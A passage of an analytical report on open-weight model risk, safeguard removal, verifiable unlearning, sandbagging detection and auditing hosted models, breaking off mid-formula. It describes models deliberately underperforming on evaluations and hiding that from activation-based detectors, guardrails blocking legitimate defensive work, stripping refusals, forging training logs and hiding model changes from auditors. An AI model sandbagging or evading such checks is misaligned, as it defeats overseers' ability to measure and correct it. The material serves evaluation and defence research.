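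On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

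## Models whose weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't change, withdraw or switch off the copies that people download. This protects customers from the kind of interference the Pentagon feared from Anthropic, but it also protects criminals who have a copy.

### What publication changes

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a safety filter with it. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released safety classifiers to go with their open-weight models, but leaving the classifier out takes no skill, because the user can just not start it. Only safety measures built into the weights come with the file, and anyone who has the file can fine-tune or edit the weights.

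Developers also can't recall weights they have released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was getting over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If someone had found a similar fault there, OpenAI could have published a better version, but existing copies would have kept working. Governments face the same limit. The June export controls took Fable 5 away from everyone because Anthropic could switch off its own service. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers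 lose that control once they publish the weights.

A safeguard in a published model stays in place only if each person who downloads the model leaves it alone. If one in 10,000 of those three million monthly downloads goes to someone who wants to remove the refusals, that makes 300 a month, and any one of those people can upload the altered model for everybody else. Companies now sell such models too. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a start-up called Abliteration launched a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

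### Checking the file and checking who runs what

If the developer in the nerve-agent example publishes the weights that outside experts tested in March, the official can download the file in April and compare its hash with the one from March. Anyone else can do the same without asking the developer, which a hosted model doesn't allow.

Checking the hash of one copy of a model doesn't show what other people run. Someone who fine-tunes the model at home has no reason to submit the new file for checking. A business can build a product on an altered copy under a new name, and its customers may never learn which model they are using.

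Researchers can compare two models' weights files and judge whether one model was derived from the other. Casper and colleagues say that comparing one pair takes little compute, but that mapping a whole site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models made by merging several others. They require both files, so researchers can't use them on a copy that its owner keeps private.

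### The case for publishing

Much of the evidence on whether safeguards last exists because developers published weights. TamperBench and the November 2026 removal study could fine-tune and edit their models only because the weights were available. A company that hosts its model can let outsiders test it, but the company chooses who they are and what they may do.

Published weights also make users less dependent on the vendor. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Open models are sometimes also useful when a vendor's safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used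 an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. Those guardrails evidently failed to recognize that the investigators were defending a network.

Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, describes a July letter in which those companies and others urged the US to build its own open ecosystem. They argued that restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, which also helps attackers. In UK AISI's tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

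### The case for holding back

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. If nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, waiting leaves the developer free to publish later or not at all. The case for waiting is strongest when someone is using the delay to learn more about the danger, and it weakens if the delay has no end.

The narrowing gap between open and closed models makes the decision more pressing. UK AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that models must attack over many steps. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February, and about as well on the networks as one from November 2025. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models the institute tested through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the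 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of the February model.

UK AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period between closed models gaining a new skill and open models gaining it. During this period, the developers of the closed models can give the skill to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Once an open model has the skill, attackers can use it without filters.

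GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced this ability as a first for its own Mythos Preview only months earlier. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

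GLM-5.3's performance relative to the best closed models varies by task. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at writing exploits (54.4% against 78.0%). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. No open model had done better in the firm's tests, though the leading closed models had.

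### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry also examined whether American policy was forcing companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

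The chairs' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, and that one assistant built this way handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

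The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also warn that Chinese developers are tightening their licences, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A company like Airbnb would then still have its existing copy but might not get the next version.

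*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations among the report's twelve. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an AI bill of materials, which lists the AI components in a product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

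These proposals address dependence on China better than they address misuse. The report says anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, and a ban on federal contractors using the model wouldn't hinder a hacker who has a copy. A bill of materials would show honest companies what they are running. An American open model's safeguards could be stripped too, unless its developers found one that still works after the weights are published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, addresses this problem more directly by proposing that safer open models be the national priority.

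The US had not banned Chinese open models outright as of mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Wright reports that the government's voluntary pre-release safety checks, introduced in August, exempt open models.

### Staging and testing before publication

A developer can leave publishing a model's weights until the last step, since it is irreversible, rather than publishing them immediately or never. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in this process, from choosing the training data to tracing copies after release.

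The first step is to filter the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, so how a developer filters probably matters. Nobody knows how well filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

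In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access, watches what they do, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August, gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions, and delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The safeguards can't have improved much, given how easily Fasano and colleagues got past them in September. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared while the weights were still unpublished. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but leaves little time to fix serious problems.

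A developer could also publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. It could then monitor how people use the model and still shut the model down. Running a model this way is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them.

The most informative step a developer can take before publishing a model's weights is to attack the model. The developer assumes that attackers will remove the model's refusals, so it fine-tunes a copy on dangerous examples, as they would, and measures what the altered copy can do. It publishes the weights only if that copy's capabilities stay below a limit set in advance.

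The result of a pre-release fine-tuning test depends on how much effort the developer puts into it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, and the score on the exploit-writing test rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and a pre-release test with a small fine-tuning budget would have greatly underestimated what someone could train the model to do. Attackers can also prune a model, merge it with others or compress it, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet worked out which of these attacks a worst-case test must include.

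Most developers of open models have reported little of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation:

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
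| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies | 0 |

Only the gpt-oss report included tampering tests, which OpenAI covered in a separate paper. Of the six mentions of training data, some are three sentences or shorter, and some concern later fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Developers may do more than they report. Z.ai's 2025 report mentioned none of the five safeguards, so the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 was at least a change in what it was willing to announce.

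### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a release should be compared with. Its marginal risk is the extra harm it makes possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

If attackers already have an open model that is nearly as good, the two terms are nearly equal, and withholding the new model would deprive researchers and businesses of it for hardly any gain in safety. In July this seemed true of Kimi K3. In the joint British and American evaluation, the model did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of 41 exploit-writing tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

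The argument is weaker for a model that outperforms other open models. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on exploit writing and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so these tests suggest that attackers had no equally capable open substitute in August. They could try a closed model instead, but they would first have to get past its filters, as UK AISI partly did with Fable 5. Closed models therefore belong in the comparison, but at less than their full capability.

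Developers can also make the same argument about every release in turn. If each of ten successive models enables 5% more harm than the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet the tenth enables about 63% more harm than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Supporters of openness make the good point that one developer's restraint doesn't stop the others, since an American rule against publishing weights, for example, wouldn't bind the Chinese developer Z.ai.

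Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond closed ones. They expect the answer to differ between models, because publishing some could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could concentrate too much power.

### Whether removal can cost enough

The middle course also depends on making a removed capability expensive to restore. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack such defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. They add that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The House chairs' figure of a few thousand dollars is higher, but it is for GLM-5.3, a very large model with 753 billion weights.

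If undoing a safety measure costs a few thousand dollars, that might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang. Once the gang or a hobbyist has posted a modified copy of a published model, though, the teenager can use it without paying. The cost of undoing the measure therefore protects a published model only if it deters the most capable person who is willing to share the result. With a hosted model, the developer can block a successful attack before the next person tries it.

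O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training material is harder to get than computing power, although Casper and colleagues don't think anyone has established that. The claim is more plausible for nerve agents than for hacking, because dangerous chemistry depends partly on texts that few people have. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in simulated environments, which an attacker with enough money could also build. The official might reasonably let a developer publish a model that never learned the chemistry if testers had tried hard to teach it and failed. To approve publishing a model that is good at writing exploits, she would have to rely mainly on the argument that attackers already have something as good.

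## Whether a test can show that a capability is gone

If testers can't get a model to explain nerve-agent chemistry, the model may not know any, or the testers may not have tried the right approach. No number of failures proves that the model lacks the capability, because the next prompt or round of fine-tuning might produce a complete and correct answer, which would prove that the model has it.

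Failures do provide some evidence. Suppose the official in the nerve-agent example draws 30 questions at random from a large pool, and the model fails them all. A model that could answer 10% of the pool would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so she can be fairly confident that the model would fail on at least 90% of the pool. But this estimate applies only to questions drawn at random. A poisoner rewords one question until something works, or fine-tunes the model, and her 30 failures are very weak evidence that these methods would fail.

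### Why the weights can't show what a model learned from

Privacy researchers met a similar problem earlier, when people began asking companies to delete their records from trained models. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, considered a developer who claims to have deleted a record but hasn't. Many unlearning methods count as successful if the new weights are close to those that retraining without the record would give. Thudi and colleagues argue that this definition fails:

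1. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each one, and moves the weights according to the average.
2. Only the average affects the weights, so two batches of different records with the same average have the same effect.
3. The developer can therefore search its training log for every batch that includes the unwanted record, and replace it with a batch that lacks the record but has nearly the same average. This is called forging.
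4. If the search succeeds each time, the log describes a way of reaching the same final weights without the record. By the definition above, the model has unlearned the record, although nobody has changed the model.

Therefore, neither the final weights nor a full series of checkpoints can prove that the developer didn't use the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim developers can make about unlearning is that they followed a particular procedure.

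A model with a single weight w is enough to show how forging works. Suppose w is currently 1, the model predicts y as w·x, and its error is ½(wx − y)². Each record's gradient is then (wx − y)·x.

| Record | x | y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Records A and B have an average gradient of −3, and so do records C and D. If the program subtracts 0.1 times the average from the weight w, either batch takes w from 1 to 1.3. When the person behind record A asks for its deletion, a developer who used A and B can write "C and D" in the log, and an inspector who reruns the step with C and D will also get 1.3.

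A real model has millions of weights or more, and the forged batch has to match the original on all of them, so the match is only approximate. Larger batches are easier to match because their average gradients differ less. If the gradients of single records have total variance σ² around their mean, the chance that the average gradient of b records lies at least ε from that mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 records and 1% for batches of 10,000.

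Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one that produced weights closest to the logged ones. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged weights differed from the logged weights by about 0.000001.

### Whether an inspector would catch a forged log

An inspector who reruns a training step can't require an exact match, because computers round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise on several types of network and found that the errors left by forging were often several orders of magnitude larger. Even an error of a millionth is suspicious if honest reruns differ by far less.

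Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They estimate the share of possible records that would produce nearly the same gradient as the deleted one. Under mild assumptions, this share shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted mismatch, d is the number of values in a record, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20 and ε is 0.01, the share is about 10⁻²⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual records, which an inspector could look for.

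These replies make forged logs less worrying, at least where the inspector has the complete log and can rerun its steps, but the inspector still can't tell from the finished weights alone which records the developer used.

They also don't deal with near-copies. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a data set may contain another record with almost the same gradient as the deleted one. Even if the developer really deletes the record and retrains from scratch, the model will still learn much the same thing from the near-copy.

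### From single records to capabilities

Training data usually contains many near-copies of the information behind a dangerous capability. A developer could delete one paper on a nerve agent and prove that it had done so, but the model could still learn the same chemistry from ten other papers. Proof that a record was deleted is therefore weak evidence that the capability is gone.

Thudi and colleagues' result applies only partly here, because it concerns where the weights came from, whereas a capability depends on what the weights can do. Two identical model files have the same capabilities, whatever text they were trained on. The file therefore determines whether the model has the capability, but the official needs an open-ended search to find out.

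The result does apply if the developer says it filtered the chemistry out of the training data. She can't confirm that from the weights and would have to check the training process. Even then she would want to test the model, since the filter may have missed something.

### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptographic proofs now let a verifier check some procedures without trusting the developer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, which, like a hash, makes any later change detectable. It then runs the computation and produces a short proof that the committed output follows from the committed input. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the data or weights.

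In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) built such a system for deletion requests. It proves that the developer trained the model on a committed data set, that the developer ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and that the requested record is not in the new data set. A user who also checks the proofs for later updates can tell that the developer hasn't put the record back. But the developer could add the same information under a new identifier, a problem the paper leaves open.

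The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the program has to turn every arithmetic operation into equations. The largest network tested had one hidden layer of four neurons, so it had a few dozen weights. Proving that it had been trained on 100 records took 42 million equations and 24 minutes.

Wang and colleagues add a defence against forging. A cheating developer with 1,024 records and batches of ten could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10²³ batches at each step. Their system assigns records to batches using a random number that anyone can check and the developer can't influence, which leaves only 103 batches in each pass through the data. Their test network was tiny too, with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. A proof covering one training step took about a second.

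Proving that a single edit was done correctly takes far less time than proving a training run. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) designed a method for companies that send a model to customers' phones, which then adapt it to their owners. The company later sends each phone a list of weights to set to zero. The phone zeroes them, adjusts other weights by a formula to limit the damage, and proves that it followed the procedure. For a standard image classifier with about 86 million weights, the proof took two hours on a server, and checking it took ten minutes. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining would take 25 million hours, or nearly 3,000 years.

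If proving time grew in line with model size, a similar edit to GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, would take about two years on the same machine. Developers could split the work among many machines, so model size may not rule this out. A more basic limit is that the proof covers the edit, not its effect. Maheri and colleagues learned by testing the models, not from the proof, that accuracy on the images to forget fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost exactly the 50.1% of a retrained model. They describe removing whole concepts, rather than particular records, as an open challenge.

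A developer could in principle prove to the official that it had applied RMU to its model. That proof would not show that the capability was gone, because Łucki and colleagues largely reversed RMU's effect with ten harmless samples.

A tester would also need to know that the public gets the edited model. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest company could delete a record from one copy of its model and keep answering customers with another. Their system uses trusted hardware to tie later answers to the copy that went through unlearning.

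### Testing the unlearning algorithm

If the developer can prove which algorithm it ran, someone still has to find out whether the algorithm works. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published a way to do this in July 2026. Their standard says that for any pattern S an observer might look for in a model,

Pr[S in the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[S in a model trained without the data]

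and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1, no pattern is more than about 10.5% likelier in one model than in the other. With ε at 50, it could be 5 × 10²¹ times likelier, so the guarantee is worthless.

In the audit, a program secretly picks half of a set of candidate batches, trains a model on them together with the ordinary data, and then runs the algorithm to unlearn them. The auditor sees only the final model and guesses which batches were picked, skipping any that are too uncertain. If unlearning worked perfectly, about half of the guesses would be right. If the auditor gets 18 out of 20 right in run after run, the algorithm leaves traces of the batches in the model, and a formula converts the score into a lower bound on ε at a chosen level of confidence.

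Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried this on image and text data. Algorithms with a mathematical guarantee got very small values, consistent with their guarantees. Algorithms without one, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained data, often got values above 50 or 60.

The audit can refute a claim but can't confirm one, because a small value may mean either that the algorithm works or that the auditor guessed badly. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning. This would be far too expensive for a large language model, so a regulator would have to audit the algorithm on small models and hope that the result holds for larger ones. Finally, the audit measures the influence of particular batches, so the problem of the ten other papers applies here too.

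### Setting a budget for recovery

Since no test can prove that a capability is absent, a developer can make a narrower claim that testers can check. Testers get a fixed budget and try to restore the capability. They then make the same attempt on a reference model that never had it, because fine-tuning on chemistry teaches some chemistry to any model. The result to report is

gap = best score after attacking the tested model − best score after attacking the reference model

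where both attacks stay within the budget. A large gap means that the tested model had kept something that made recovery easier.

To be checkable, the claim has to state its terms. In the nerve-agent case, they might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | The file whose hash the official recorded in March |
| Task | 2,000 questions on the agent's chemistry, which the developer hasn't seen |
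| Question formats | Multiple choice, yes or no for each option, and written answers |
| Budget | 2,000 hours on one chip, 300 million tokens of published chemistry, three engineers for four weeks |
| Access | The weights, but none of the developer's older files |
| Precision | The 16-bit file that the service loads, and a copy compressed to 4 bits |
| Reference model | A model of the same size, trained on data without the chemistry |
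| Limit | A gap of at most 7 percentage points, including sampling error |

The claim lists question formats and precision because Proud and Fram's results depended on both.

Suppose both models score 26% on the multiple-choice questions before the attack, close to guessing. After the attack, the tested model scores 41% and the reference model 38%, and the gaps in the other formats are smaller. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error on the difference is about 3 points either way, so the true gap is probably no more than 6 points and the claim holds. If the tested model had reached 62%, the gap would have been 24 points, and the official could conclude that most of the chemistry knowledge had survived.

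The 41% score matters as well as the gap. The gap shows whether the removal worked, but the danger of publishing the model depends on how much it can help a poisoner. If experts think a model that scores 41% is already useful to a poisoner, this one is still dangerous to publish even though the removal worked.

The reference model is the hardest part to get, since few developers will train a large model twice. Developers could instead compare a smaller pair of models, as Shilov and colleagues did with their biology models.

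A claim about how hard a capability is to recover covers only the attacks that the testers tried. It should list those attacks, and it should lapse when someone finds one that takes fewer resources. For example, the unlearning method RMU withstood Li and colleagues' search for prompts that would recover the capability, but it failed when Łucki and colleagues adapted that search to RMU.

### Models that underperform on purpose

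All these scores measure what a model can do only if it is trying to answer. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it can. They build such models for study by training them to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly when it doesn't. A dishonest developer could train a model the same way before an inspection.

A model might also underperform on a test without anyone having planned it, if it has learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Thirty exam-style questions about one nerve agent, from a new account with no other history, look a lot like a test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) cites earlier research in which leading models underperformed on evaluations.

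Clumsy sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can push a model's score below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 50 right and will hardly ever get fewer than 30. A model that gets 22 right must know many of the answers in order to avoid them, unless it is failing to give valid answers. A more skilled sandbagger would aim for about 50, which would make its score indistinguishable from that of a model that knows nothing.

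Fine-tuning is a natural countermeasure to sandbagging. A sandbagging model still has the knowledge in its weights, so training it on some correct answers may be enough to get it to answer other questions correctly too. This is one more reason to try to restore a capability instead of only asking questions that test for it. Other researchers have added random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt the sandbagging and reveal the hidden capability.

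### Reading concealed knowledge from activations

Dingeto's September 2026 paper describes a way to look for a model's hidden knowledge without relying on its answers. The method draws on a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and watches for a stronger physical reaction to the true one.

The tester shows the model a question with its possible answers and records the activations at the last token of each option. Beforehand, using questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the tester computes a direction:

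w = average of (activations for the correct option − mean activations for the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is the dot product of its activations with w, and the model appears to recognise the option with the highest score. Suppose there are only two activations and w is (2, 1). If the activations for options A to D are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 1), the scores are 2, 1, 7 and 3, so the model seems to recognise C. If it answers A, the difference of 5 between the scores for C and A suggests that it is hiding something.

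Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method picked out the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. It also worked on a model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag (85%) and on a password-locked model that other researchers had built (93%).

By contrast, unlearning with RMU lowered the method's success on a nine-billion-weight model from 85% to 39%, about the same as for unknown questions (35%). When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, success fell to 34% on that subject and from 91% to 68% on biology.

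The method is less reliable at telling whether the model knew the right answer to a particular question it got wrong. Given one question whose answer the sandbagging model was hiding and one whose answer it didn't know, the detector scored the hidden one higher 72% of the time. A detector that used only the model's behaviour did so 65% of the time. On the password-locked model the figures were 89% and 85%, and on another outside model the behavioural detector did slightly better than the one that read activations. Reading activations helped most when the model gave its wrong answers confidently.

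Dingeto classes the low reading after RMU as erasure rather than concealment. He defines knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without any change to the weights. But Łucki and colleagues' adapted search brought back most of what RMU had suppressed using only prompts. Proud and Fram's RMU models could also still recognise true answers when asked about them one at a time. So a low reading shows only that the method used to take it can't find the knowledge, not that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge.

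A high reading is much better evidence, since a model is very unlikely to keep picking the right options by chance. With a high reading, the official would have good reason to reject a claim that the capability had been removed, even if the model had failed every question she asked.

A developer who knows about the method can defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to sandbag and to hide the signal. When given its trigger, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. Without the trigger, the method found the right option only 34% of the time, compared with 31% for questions the model didn't know the answer to. The method also needs a list of possible answers. For open questions, the tester has to build this list from the model's own samples. To calibrate the detector, the tester needs a checkpoint from before the unlearning or sandbagging, and the official would have to get it from the developer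 whose claim she is checking.

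## Detecting a changed model or safeguard by querying it

Most people who depend on a model never see its weights. They send requests to a service and read the answers. With only that access, a customer or auditor can learn a lot about whether the model has changed, but less about whether its filters have.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has computed, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did so for two open-weight models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

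Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a way to do this:

1. The auditor picks some prompts and collects several answers to each from the service.
2. She collects equally many answers from a reference she trusts, such as a published model running on her own machine.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions where both have the same token.
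4. She adds the average count for pairs within the service's answers to the average for pairs within the reference's answers, and subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each. The result is the distance between the two.
5. She checks whether chance could easily produce a distance that large.

Suppose the reference answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers "one blue car" and "one blue bus". The two answers from each source have the same word in two positions. Pairs with one answer from each source match in 0.5 positions on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. To judge whether 3 is large, the auditor can pool the four answers and divide them into two pairs in other ways. The only two alternatives give distances of 0 and −3. The real grouping gives the largest distance, but this would happen by chance a third of the time, so four answers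 are far too few. With hundreds of answers there are vastly more possible groupings, so the real one is much less likely to give the largest distance by chance.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia passage, and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes in this experiment were compressing the weights to lower precision and adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

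They also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass of 42 steps, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages. So if a developer fine-tuned a model to restore its knowledge of nerve-agent chemistry, its answers to harmless questions might shift enough for the official to notice. Very short fine-tuning, like the eight steps that broke refusal training in Proud and Fram's experiments, could be harder to detect.

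In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test can't show whether a company compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly.

A provider can also hide a change by applying it to only some requests. When Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from a compressed copy of a large Llama model, the test did no better than chance once the copy supplied 20% of the answers.

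A bigger limitation for the official is that all 25 prompts were harmless. A filter that acts only on questions about nerve agents doesn't change answers about Wikipedia passages, so those answers can't show whether it is on. She would have to include requests that the filter is supposed to block. The same kind of comparison also works on actions. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an AI agent's choice of tools.

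### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked for a random answer, models tend to favour particular answers, and these differ from model to model. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these preferences as fingerprints to identify models. Bruckner gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a colour or tossing a coin, in four languages, and usually repeated each of the 40 combinations 30 times. Collecting all the responses cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

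An auditor checks a service by measuring the distance between its answers and a trusted fingerprint, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and different models 0.46 apart. With any cutoff, she will sometimes reject the right model and sometimes accept a wrong one. At the cutoff where these two error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 queries.

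An auditor who checked 100 honest services at the first setting would wrongly flag about seven, so a mismatch justifies little more than a closer look. The real rate may well be higher, because Bruckner's figure comes from two halves of the same collection. When he compared companies that claimed to serve the same model, ten of 34 pairs differed by more than some pairs of different models do. He also left out models that can't answer without a hidden reasoning stage. Fingerprints go out of date when a developer updates its model.

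Bruckner excluded refusals so that changes to safety measures wouldn't affect the fingerprint. That makes sense for identifying a model, but the method is then useless for checking a filter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so their fingerprints should be nearly identical, even though one blocks requests that the other answers.

### Comparing a closed model with its own past

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. A match suggests that nothing has changed since the auditor collected the first set, but it doesn't show that the service was as advertised at that time. If the service's nerve-agent filter was already missing in March, for example, comparing March's answers with April's would not reveal the problem.

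Monitoring of this kind has become very cheap. Some services return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for likely tokens, which are far more informative than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back, and compared the averages of these logarithms over time. In tests on small models, this could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. They put the cost at 14 cents a year for a typical commercial model, against $146 for hourly model equality testing. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the logarithms.

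A second method needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The service picks token i with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

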